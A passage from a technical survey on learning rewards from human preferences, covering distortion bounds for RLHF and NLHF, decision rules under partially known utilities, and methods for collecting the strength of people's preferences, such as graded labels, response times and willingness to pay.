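This is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large. The proof uses a population in which a few people care a lot about one response and everyone else has weak preferences. Suppose β is 10. About 4.8% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The two groups' preferences balance exactly, so every response wins half its comparisons. The data therefore cannot distinguish A from the others, even though its average utility is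 0.048 and theirs is about 0.0095, a ratio of 5.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee. It doesn't give each response a reward. Instead, it looks for a policy whose responses win at least half their comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. Let U(π) be the average utility of this policy and U(π\*) that of the best permitted policy. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is ¼, and its average slope between 0 and β is ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Gölz and colleagues use these two slopes to show that

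win rate of π against π\* − ½ ≤ β × [¼ × U(π) − ℓ × U(π\*)].

The left-hand side can't be negative, because π wins at least half its comparisons with π\*. So the distortion U(π\*)/U(π) is at most ¼ / ℓ, which equals the lower bound above.

RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Its distortion is at most the square of the same expression if nothing keeps the policy close to a reference model. The table gives both guarantees for three values of β.

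| β | NLHF, the best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The true worst case for RLHF lies between the values in the two columns, and for large β it is at least about β. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. NLHF has a better guarantee, but it doesn't give a better result in every case. With only two responses, RLHF and NLHF both favour whichever one wins more of the pooled comparisons, so NLHF would also choose X in the 60/40 case with β = 50.

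RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which its distortion grows exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and there are three responses. Nearly everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, but one person in 4,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The reference model almost never produces C, so training can only shift probability between A and B. But in the comparison data, A and B are nearly always compared with C. B wins 0.030% of these comparisons, because a few people value it highly, and A wins 0.025%. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although A's average utility is about 400 times higher.

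This case is contrived, and detecting such a small difference in win rates would take an enormous number of comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference model produces. In a representative setting, a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be has distortion roughly proportional to β × B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of how much more often a response appears in one source than in the other. If a response is 1,000 times as common among the comparisons as in the reference model's output, B must be at least ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. With no mismatch, the distortion is at most proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

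Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and the second qualifies the first. RLHF does not necessarily fail badly when people disagree, and developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the reference model's own responses. Some loss still remains, because the lower bound applies to every method that is given one comparison per person.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how average utility would change if RLHF gave slightly more weight to one source of training comparisons. At the RLHF solution, these effects average to zero across the sources, but average utility can be at its highest only if each effect is zero. Giving more weight to some people's comparisons could therefore still raise average utility, but the comparisons don't show which people should get more weight.

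### Different responses for different people

A system that knows something about its users can avoid part of the trade-off that a single policy forces between them. If a chatbot could tell the two groups in the 60/40 case apart, it could give X to one and Y to the other. With the utilities above, average utility would be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46, compared with 0.4 for giving everyone Y. A ranking from each group is enough to make this choice, because neither group's gain comes at the other's expense.

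Real groups overlap and their members disagree. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that uses one comparison per person to learn a single policy whose responses depend on the user's groups. With enough data, the method achieves the same worst-case guarantee as NLHF within every group at once. If a group's members share a favourite response and the policy is free to choose it, the guaranteed distortion for that group approaches 1.

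They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treating the ratings as utilities. In each simulated comparison, the coffee with the higher rating won, with ties broken at random. This corresponds to an infinite β, for which the theory provides no guarantee. They calculated the distortion for each of six overlapping groups, such as one defined by expertise in coffee, and averaged the worst group's distortion over many runs. The average was 1.08 for their method, 1.28 for NLHF and 1.12 for the starting policy, which chose coffees nearly or entirely at random. Random choice did better than NLHF on this measure because NLHF raised average utility across the whole population but lowered it for several of the groups.

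These losses are far smaller than the theoretical worst cases. One reason is that the experiment kept every policy, including the best one used for comparison, fairly close to random choice, which limits how much their utilities can differ. People's feelings about coffee may also vary less in strength than their need for medical advice or financial aid. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, and describe the study as exploratory.

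## How can one decide when only some strengths of preference are known?

People who can't put numbers on outcomes can often still say that one improvement matters more to them than another, and that can be enough to decide. In the original choice between B for certain and a fair coin toss for A or C, suppose the person says that moving from C to B matters more to them than moving from B to A. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, u(B) − 0 > 1 − u(B), so u(B) is above 0.5. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so B for certain is better.

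The same knowledge isn't enough to decide every choice. A gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C is worth 0.7. It is better than B if u(B) is 0.6 but worse if u(B) is 0.9, and both values are consistent with what the person said.

### Preference systems

*Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) represents this kind of knowledge as a preference system, a set of outcomes with two rankings. R1 ranks the outcomes. R2 ranks exchanges, in which a person gives up one outcome for another that is at least as good. In the example, R1 puts A above B and B above C, and R2 puts exchanging C for B above exchanging B for A. Both rankings must be transitive, but either can leave some pairs unranked because data are missing or the person has no settled view. Ordinary choices reveal R1, but R2 usually requires separate questions, which the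 next section discusses.

A preference system is consistent if at least one utility function u respects both rankings:

- if R1 puts a above b, then u(a) > u(b);
- if R2 puts exchanging b for a above exchanging d for c, then u(a) − u(b) > u(c) − u(d).

A tie in either ranking requires the corresponding values to be equal. A utility function that meets all these conditions is called admissible, and the system represents the set of all admissible functions. With the ends of the scale fixed at 0 and 1, the admissible functions in the example are those with u(B) between 0.5 and 1.

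Some stated preferences contradict each other. A person who ranks A above B can't also prefer exchanging C for B to exchanging C for A, because that would require u(B) > u(A). A linear programme can detect such contradictions by finding utilities between 0 and 1 that satisfy every strict inequality by the largest possible margin ε. The inequalities are consistent exactly when this ε is above zero. For example, if a person ranks A above B and B above C, and prefers exchanging C for B to exchanging B for A, then with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 the inequalities hold by 1 − u(B), u(B) and 2·u(B) − 1. The smallest of these is largest at u(B) = 2/3, where ε = 1/3.

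If R2 ranks no exchanges, the system is purely ordinal. The information is partially cardinal if R2 ranks some exchanges but the admissible functions still differ in more than their zero and unit. Even a complete R2 may not produce a fully cardinal scale. With only three outcomes, the person's one answer completes the ranking of exchanges, but u(B) can still be anything between 0.5 and 1. Adding outcomes can narrow this range. For example, suppose there is a fourth outcome D, and exchanging C for D, D for B, and B for A are equally good. Each exchange must then be worth 1/3, so u(B) is exactly 2/3.

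### Preferring what every admissible function supports

The most cautious rule that Jansen and colleagues consider is a form of dominance, which ranks one option above another when its expected utility is at least as high under every admissible utility function. If the probabilities are also only partly known, this must hold for every admissible combination of probabilities and utilities. As long as the admissible set contains the person's true utility function, the rule never ranks an option above one with higher expected utility.

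Another linear programme checks the condition by finding the admissible utilities least favourable to an option. B dominates the even toss because its advantage can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. Neither B nor the 70% gamble dominates the other, since B could be worse by almost 0.2 or better by almost 0.3.

With a fully cardinal scale and known probabilities, this rule is the same as maximising expected utility. With a complete ranking and nothing in R2, it becomes first-order stochastic dominance, where one option dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of the ranking. An even chance of A or B dominates B for certain, but an even chance of A or C doesn't.

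Cailloux and Destercke describe the same idea for choices with several criteria, where one option is "necessarily preferred" to another if it ranks higher under every model that fits the person's answers. Suppose a person prefers scores of (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and a criterion on which two options score equally doesn't affect the comparison. The person must then prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but we can't tell whether they prefer (1, 1, 1) to (0, 2, 2).

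### The cost of caution

Dominance can leave many choices open. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, someone has three job offers whose salaries and benefits depend on which of four economic scenarios occurs. They know which scenarios are more likely but not the exact probabilities, and they can't compare benefits such as child care and flexible hours. Dominance doesn't rank any job above another.

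Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, tried to make decisions without numbers, using only a ranking of outcomes and a ranking of how likely events are. Their method either settled few decisions or led to very risky ones.

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) defends stochastic dominance against the charge that it is too weak. A person's total payoff usually includes a part that their choice doesn't affect. For example, someone choosing a pension fund is also uncertain what their other assets will be worth. Tarsney proves that if this background uncertainty is large enough, an option with a higher expected payoff dominates one with a lower expected payoff. But the proof adds payoffs together, so it assumes a cardinal scale and can't replace missing information about strength of preference.

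### A minimum size for differences

Jansen and colleagues leave fewer cases undecided by assuming a minimum difference δ. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, and two outcomes must differ in utility by at least δ if one is strictly preferred to the other. If R2 ranks one exchange strictly above another, the values of the two exchanges must also differ by at least δ. In the example, u(B) must then lie between (1 + δ)/2 and 1 − δ.

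| δ | Possible values of u(B) | B or the even toss? | B or the 70% gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1 | B | Undecided |
| 0.1 | 0.55 to 0.9 | B | Undecided |
| 0.3 | 0.65 to 0.7 | B | Gamble |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | B | Gamble |

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, prove that raising δ can remove options from the undominated set but never add any. They illustrate this with invented data on six algorithms in five scenarios. Running time and performance have cardinal scores, but explainability has only ordinal grades. R2 therefore ranks one improvement above another only if it is at least as large on both cardinal scores and its step in explainability covers the other's, as a step from grade 0.4 to 0.8 covers one from 0.5 to 0.7. Steps from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.9 are not comparable.

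A standard Pareto comparison rejects an algorithm only if another is at least as good on every measure in every scenario and better in at least one case. This comparison kept all six algorithms. Dominance kept three when δ was 0, two when δ was half its maximum, and one when δ was at its maximum.

These extra decisions depend on an extra assumption. In the example with A, B and C, the 70% gamble wins at δ = 0.3 because the assumption rules out B being nearly as good as A, though the person never ruled this out. δ can be interpreted as the smallest difference in utility that a person can notice, but it is hard to measure when the rankings are partial. For a related set of rules, Jansen and colleagues suggest raising δ until one option wins, then asking the person whether smaller differences can be ignored. If the person says no, the choice stays open.

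A large δ is also impossible when there are many outcomes. If R1 strictly ranks n outcomes from best to worst, the n − 1 steps between them add up to 1, so δ can't exceed 1/(n − 1). For a ranking of 1,001 responses from a language model, the limit is 0.001.

### Worst-case and averaging rules

Other rules give an answer unless there is an exact tie. The table shows the results of applying four of them to the choice between B and the 70% gamble, with δ = 0.

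| Rule | Score for B | Score for the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case expected utility (maximin) | 0.5 | 0.7 | Gamble |
| Highest best-case expected utility (maximax) | 1 | 0.7 | B |
| Smallest worst-case loss (minimax regret) | 0.2 | 0.3 | B |
| Highest average, if all values of u(B) are equally likely | 0.75 | 0.7 | B |

Jansen and colleagues study maximin, maximax and weighted mixtures of the two. In their example, all of these favour the same job, the one with the best outcome in the most likely scenario. Its expected utility is at least 0.25, while that of the other two jobs could be 0. Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice under each utility function. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes it as popular in systems that recommend options from incomplete information about a user's preferences.

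Averaging requires a probability for each admissible function, which a preference system doesn't provide. If values of u(B) near 0.5 are more likely than the others, the average can fall below 0.7, and the gamble is then the better choice by this rule.

These rules also depend on how we fix the scale. If we instead set u(B) to 0 and u(A) to 1, then u(C) must be below −1 and has no lower limit. The gamble's worst case therefore has no lower limit either, and maximin now picks B, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. Dominance avoids this problem because changing the zero or unit of a utility function never changes which option has the higher expected utility.

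A simpler version of maximin picks the option whose worst outcome ranks highest. It needs no utilities, but it can ignore useful information. In an example adapted from Jansen and colleagues, a farmer ranks harvests as excellent, good, fair and poor. Maize gives an excellent harvest in a dry year and a poor one in a wet year, while barley gives a fair one in a dry year and a good one in a wet year. The farmer knows that dry years are at least as likely as wet ones, and that going from fair to excellent matters more than going from poor to good. Maize therefore has higher expected utility under every admissible utility function, but the simpler rule picks barley because its worst harvest is fair instead of poor.

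### Robust choice when the reward is only partly identified

Preference systems come from decision theory. Jansen (2025), in *Contributions to the Decision Theoretic Foundations of Machine Learning and Robust Statistics*, collects work that builds on them to compare classifiers and benchmark algorithms by several criteria. It also covers related work on selecting training examples that a model has labelled itself. These uses don't involve learning a reward function, but reward learning faces a similar problem when many rewards fit the data.

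*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses both demonstrations and comparisons to build the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the data. A comparison requires the return of one course of action to be at least as high as that of another. Comparing two differences in return would add the same kind of constraint, although the paper does not include this among its examples.

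Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the x that minimises

the largest value of L(r, x) over all rewards r in the feasible set,

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. When x is a policy, the loss is the best possible return under r minus the return of x, so this is minimax regret.

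The walker who always takes the dry path shows only that the mud penalty M is at least twice the penalty L for each unit of length. Suppose both penalties are between 0 and 1, and an agent acting for the walker must choose between a dry path of length 10 and a path of length 3 with two muddy stretches. The total penalties are 10L for the dry path and 3L + 2M for the muddy one. The dry path could be worse by as much as 1.5, when L = 0.5 and M = 1, and the muddy path could be worse by as much as 2, when L = 0 and M = 1. If the agent must always take the same path, the dry path is the robust choice because its largest possible loss is smaller. If the agent can choose at random, taking the dry path on 57% of trips limits the expected loss, compared with always taking the better path, to about 0.86.

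Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest guaranteed loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If it is too large, one has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. They use a worst-case rule because their setting assigns no probabilities to the rewards in the feasible set.

The guarantee requires the true reward to be in the feasible set, so one mistaken comparison can invalidate it. The robust agent's choice also depends on the limits set on the rewards. If M could be as high as 10 and L still couldn't exceed 1, the agent would take the dry path on 87% of trips, even with no new information about the walker.

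Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another. The robust estimate is midway between the smallest and largest possible differences. In the walker's case, if both penalties are at most 1, the dry path's advantage lies between −1.5 and 2, so the estimate is 0.25 and could be wrong by up to 1.75. Lazzati and Metelli also find that when the task is to output a reward function, the robust answer may not fit the data. For instance, if only rewards of 0 and 1 for a step fit the data, the answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5.

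### Priorities without exchange rates

A preference system leaves unknown exchange rates open. A lexicographic ranking replaces them with priorities, so a less important goal matters only when options are about equally good on every more important one. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, introduce LORI, a method that learns several reward functions and their order of priority from comparisons. For each reward function rᵢ, the probability that option x is noticeably better than y is

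σ(αᵢ × [rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ]),

where αᵢ measures how consistent the choices are and εᵢ is the difference needed to count as significant. If neither option is noticeably better on the first reward, the comparison moves to the second, and so on. With one reward and a threshold of zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model. LORI learns the thresholds along with the rewards.

Hüyük and colleagues illustrate the method with examples inspired by cancer treatment and organ transplants. Suppose a doctor cares first about controlling a tumour, with a threshold of 0.2, and then about side effects, with a threshold of 0. Let both values of α be 10. If treatment X is better by 0.05 on the tumour and Y is better by 0.5 on side effects, the choice comes down to side effects 74% of the time, and the doctor prefers Y about 81% of the time overall. If X is instead better by 0.5 on the tumour, the doctor prefers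 X about 95% of the time, however much better Y is on side effects.

This is a strong assumption about what people value, whereas a gap in a preference system only means that some information is missing. LORI is a poor fit for people who would accept slightly worse tumour control to avoid very severe side effects.

Thresholds can also produce cycles. Suppose three treatments score 0, 0.15 and 0.3 on tumour control, and each stronger treatment has much worse side effects. The doctor usually prefers the weakest to the middle one and the middle one to the strongest, because these differences in tumour control are below the threshold and so side effects decide. But the difference of 0.3 between the strongest and the weakest is above the threshold, so the doctor usually prefers the strongest to the weakest. No reward function can represent this cycle, and an agent that follows these preferences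 has no best treatment to choose.

A strict priority without a threshold can be too rigid to use. A car that always put safety above progress would stay parked if driving added any risk. A threshold would let it drive, but the size of the threshold determines how much extra risk the car may take.

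## How can strength of preference be collected, and does it help?

The decision rules in the previous section need someone to say which differences in value are larger. Researchers could have people score each outcome and then subtract the scores, but they have mostly avoided this. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. A labeller's standards can drift, so that a response that gets 4 out of 5 in the morning gets a 3 after a run of better ones. People also use scales differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that labellers who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores. If Ann scores two responses 5 and 3 while Ben scores them 4 and 3, Ann may care more about the difference or may just use more of the scale.

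Numerical ratings have no fixed meaning. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, a response rated 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1. Choosing a number also takes more thought than picking the better response. Most methods therefore keep the comparison and add some information about how strong the preference is.

### Graded labels

The simplest way to collect strength of preference is to have labellers add a label such as "slightly better" to each comparison. Meta collected such labels for its language model *Llama 2* (2023), in a dataset of over 1.4 million comparisons. Labellers picked the better of two responses and said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. They also used the last label when they were unsure.

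These labels carry information. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with the labeller on 81% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set, 68% of the "better" pairs, 61% of the "slightly better" pairs and 55% of the rest. Labellers also agreed with one another more often on the more distinct pairs. However, we would see the same pattern if "significantly better" only meant that the difference was easy to spot.

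Researchers have adapted the Bradley–Terry loss to graded labels in several ways. In the table, d is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one.

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Values, from the strongest label to the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin (Llama 2) | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled loss (HelpSteer2) | −m × log σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft labels | −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

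Suppose 95% of labellers prefer a response with a typo corrected, and 95% prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The plain Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 2.9 in both cases. Now suppose the majority rate the typo correction "slightly better" and the safe advice "significantly better", while the few who disagree call the difference negligible. Adding the fixed margins raises the gaps to about 3.9 and 5.9. The safe advice now has the larger gap, but how much larger depends on the margins the researchers chose.

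The scaled loss from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human comparisons, in effect counts a strong preference three times. If everyone gives a pair the same grade, this weight doesn't change which reward gap fits the pair best. It matters only when the reward model can't fit every pair and must fit some at the expense of others. Soft labels instead give each grade a target gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.9 for the strongest label and 0.6 for the weakest.

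The benefits of margins have been modest. Meta found that a margin could improve the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially when the two responses were clearly different, but a larger margin reduced accuracy when they were similar. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished at scale. Most developers who collect grades discard them and keep only the choice of preferred response.

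A margin can also come from a continuous estimate of strength. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that such a margin improved preference modelling. But several such methods get their estimates from another reward model trained on ordinary comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum object that these methods collect no new data about strength.

### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

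Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the distances between grades from the data. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. A series of thresholds divides the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each grade. If t_k is the threshold between grade k and the next one up, then

P(grade is k or lower) = σ(t_k − d).

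Suppose labellers choose from seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with thresholds at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. For a pair with a reward gap of 2, the model predicts the strongest positive grade about 27% of the time, the middle one 35%, the weakest 20%, a tie 11%, and a grade favouring the other response in the remaining 8% or so. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the observed grades as probable as possible.

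If the rewards and thresholds already sort every training example correctly, multiplying them all by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore penalise large thresholds, which helps set the scale of the rewards. All labellers share one set of thresholds, so the method doesn't correct for differences in how they use the grades.

They trained three language models as reward models on two sets of human comparisons. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The last column shows their most successful version, whose thresholds are symmetric around zero.

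| Starting model and data | Fixed margin | Scaled loss | Soft labels | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

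Learned thresholds beat the other three methods in three of the six rows, and in four of six on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. These results don't support Afsharrad and colleagues' claim that their methods consistently match or exceed the alternatives. Afsharrad and colleagues also used a single random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Another experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues gives an idea of how much chance affects the results. They randomly moved some or all of the training grades up or down by one level. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with the original data, 82.8% with a quarter of the grades moved, 80.8% with three quarters moved and 84.6% with all of them moved. They treat this as evidence that the method is robust. It may also mean that RewardBench is a poor test of learned strength, since it only checks which response scores higher.

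A more direct test is whether the model predicts the grade itself. On validation data from HelpSteer3, it predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On 448 test examples from HelpSteer2, these figures fell to 29.7% and 72.5%. A model trained with fixed margins, with thresholds fitted afterwards, scored 16.1% and 48.7%. Learning the thresholds during training therefore helps to predict grades, although "within one level" is a lenient standard because it covers up to three of the seven grades.

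These comparisons are all between methods that use grades. In one comparison with plain Bradley–Terry, using Llama and HelpSteer2, learned thresholds reduced RewardBench errors from 433 to 282. The average size of an error, measured as how far the worse response scored above the better one, fell by 87%. But the penalty on thresholds also keeps the rewards small, so part of the 87% drop may come from a change of scale.

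### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues propose showing a labeller two comparisons that already have winners and asking which preference is stronger, so no grades are needed. If the labeller prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, then r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D). The second ranking in a preference system contains this same kind of information. The comparisons can come from different prompts, so Ann could say that getting the better dose answer matters more to her than getting the better poem.

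The idea comes from MACBETH, a method in decision analysis that builds a cardinal scale from qualitative judgements about differences. For reward learning, Chittepu and colleagues use the gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(d_strong − d_weak).

Each update treats d_weak as a fixed number, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The method also limits the margin to a fixed range and calculates it with a slowly changing copy of the model, because training is unstable without these two steps.

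A dataset of 1,000 comparisons contains 499,500 possible pairs of comparisons, but the method needs only a small fraction of them. By default, Chittepu and colleagues use two pairs for every original comparison. They tested a DPO version on UltraFeedback, where language models have scored the responses. They used the scores to work out which preference in each pair was stronger, then discarded the scores.

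The results depended on how the pairs of comparisons were chosen. When each comparison appeared equally often as the stronger one in a pair, test accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher than for the best alternative. The alternatives included a version of DPO that used the true score differences as margins. When pairs were chosen at random, strong preferences appeared more often as the stronger member. Accuracy was lower, but the learned gaps correlated better with the true ones. The balanced pairs improved accuracy on weak preferences but reduced it on strong ones, so higher overall accuracy can hide worse performance on the preferences that matter most.

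The main experiments show that a model can learn from such answers when they are consistent with a set of scores, but not how consistently people can compare two differences, particularly across unrelated prompts.

### Response times and agreement

People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference, and to agree with one another when one option is much better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such signals to infer strength of preference, so labellers don't have to report it.

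A response time that is fast for one labeller may be slow for another, so ResponseRank compares response times only within a group, such as one person's answers. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and adds an anchor with a value of 0 at the end. It then fits the reward gaps to this ranking with the Plackett–Luce model. Like LEOPARD, this model treats each place in a ranking as a noisy-rational choice from the remaining items.

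Suppose a labeller makes three comparisons in one, two and four seconds. If their reward gaps are d₁, d₂ and d₃, the probability of the ranking is

exp(d₁) / [exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + exp(d₃) + 1] × exp(d₂) / [exp(d₂) + exp(d₃) + 1] × exp(d₃) / [exp(d₃) + 1].

Gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5 give this ranking a probability of about 18%, while gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 give it about 3%. Training therefore favours larger gaps for faster answers. The anchor keeps the gaps positive, so the model also learns which response won. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to σ(d₁), the Bradley–Terry model. ResponseRank uses only the order of the times, so a labeller who stops to answer the phone distorts it little.

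Kaufmann and colleagues also introduced the Pearson distance correlation, which measures how well a model has learned strength of preference. It takes random pairs of items and correlates the absolute difference between their true utilities with the absolute difference between their learned ones. A score of 1 is ideal, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about distances. Suppose the true utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, and a model learns 1, 0.1 and 0. The order is right, but the correlation across the three pairs is about −0.3 because the model puts B near C instead of near A. A model that reversed the sign of every true utility would score 1, so researchers have to report accuracy as well. The measure also requires true utilities, which real datasets rarely have.

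In tests where programs generated both the choices and the response times, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to perform equally well. It also learned both the order and the distances better. Much of the benefit came from the response times, since shuffling them removed it. A method that assumed a fixed formula linking time to strength did worse than Bradley–Terry when the simulated labellers worked at different speeds.

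Real response times didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers in which four people judged each pair of responses. The labellers also had to grade their preferences and justify their choices, which may have obscured the link between response time and strength of preference. Ranking comparisons by agreement among the four labellers raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by stated strength, either "slight" or "clear", raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant over 30 runs.

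The researchers also trained agents on three simulated robots and a driving task, with strength signals calculated from the true returns. The learned rewards generally led to better policies, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

Agreement between labellers is the most convincing signal of preference strength, but it requires several labellers per pair. Both agreement and response time may also exaggerate the importance of obvious differences, such as typos, as the Bradley–Terry model does. A better score on RewardBench 2 doesn't rule this out.

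### Willingness to pay

Money gives people a familiar unit for comparing different kinds of improvement. Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgements from five labellers, who compared responses and stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. For some judgements, the labellers instead gave a value relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

If w is the stated amount, the reward model minimises

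(r(better response) − r(worse response) − w)².

The loss is lowest when the reward gap equals w, so a single response from an annotator sets a target for the gap. If Ann would pay $5 for the better dose answer and $1 for the better poem, the first gap should be five times as large. The amounts put gaps from different prompts on a common scale, which Whitfill and Slocum prove ordinal comparisons can't do. They also derive a version of DPO, called CDPO, by using DPO's implicit reward gap in the same formula.

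Labellers estimated that stating an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than making an ordinary comparison. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable across people. Labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time on a small set that several of them labelled.

CDPO's reward gaps predicted the stated amounts on new examples with a 56% lower mean squared error than DPO's. This suggests that the amounts contain real information about strength of preference. However, only CDPO was trained to predict these amounts, so part of its advantage may come from having the right scale. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley–Terry because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. That argument is weaker, because the model assumes logistic noise when people judge a given pair, not a logistic distribution of gaps across pairs.

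#### Choosing between two models

Whitfill and Slocum's clearest experiment tests whether payments help to choose the model a labeller prefers overall. Two models gave different answers to only three prompts. A labeller compared the answers to each prompt, stated the payment amounts, and then said which model was better overall. DPO and CDPO each used the labeller's judgements on the individual prompts to choose a mixture of the two models. A mixture counted as correct if it gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred overall.

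Suppose model 1 wins on two prompts, worth $0.20 each, and model 2 wins on a third, worth $5. If each model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, a mixture of the two has the same implicit reward gap on all three prompts. DPO then chooses model 1 because it wins on more prompts, while CDPO chooses model 2 because its total payment is higher ($5 against $0.40).

Across 401 cases, CDPO chose the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. In the 48 cases where they chose differently, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. The last two figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as correct when the labeller is indifferent.

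This is good evidence that people can report strength in a way that matches their overall judgement. But the same people supplied both the payments and the overall judgement, and three prompts are few enough to add up mentally. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which may have exaggerated the advantage.

#### Training a chatbot

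In a simulation, a reward model supplied exact differences in reward to CDPO and only the winners to DPO. CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. This shows how useful perfect information about strength of preference could be, but people can't supply it.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human data. The first four rows of the table show how often the method's implicit reward ranked two responses correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, classified the differences as substantive or stylistic. Arena-Hard measures how often a model's responses beat those of GPT-4.

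| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Substantive differences | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Stylistic differences | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the comparisons that labellers valued more and worse on style, which is the intended trade-off if style really matters less. But both methods were close to chance overall, and the results varied a lot with β, which sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. At β = 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. At β = 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly, which is worse than guessing. CDPO's gain on Arena-Hard was only 2.1 percentage points, reported without a margin of error. Accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

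The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no great difference between real and hypothetical payments, but those studies weren't about chatbot responses. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a given person, which is reasonable when the amounts are small but less so when advice could prevent serious harm.

### Sliders

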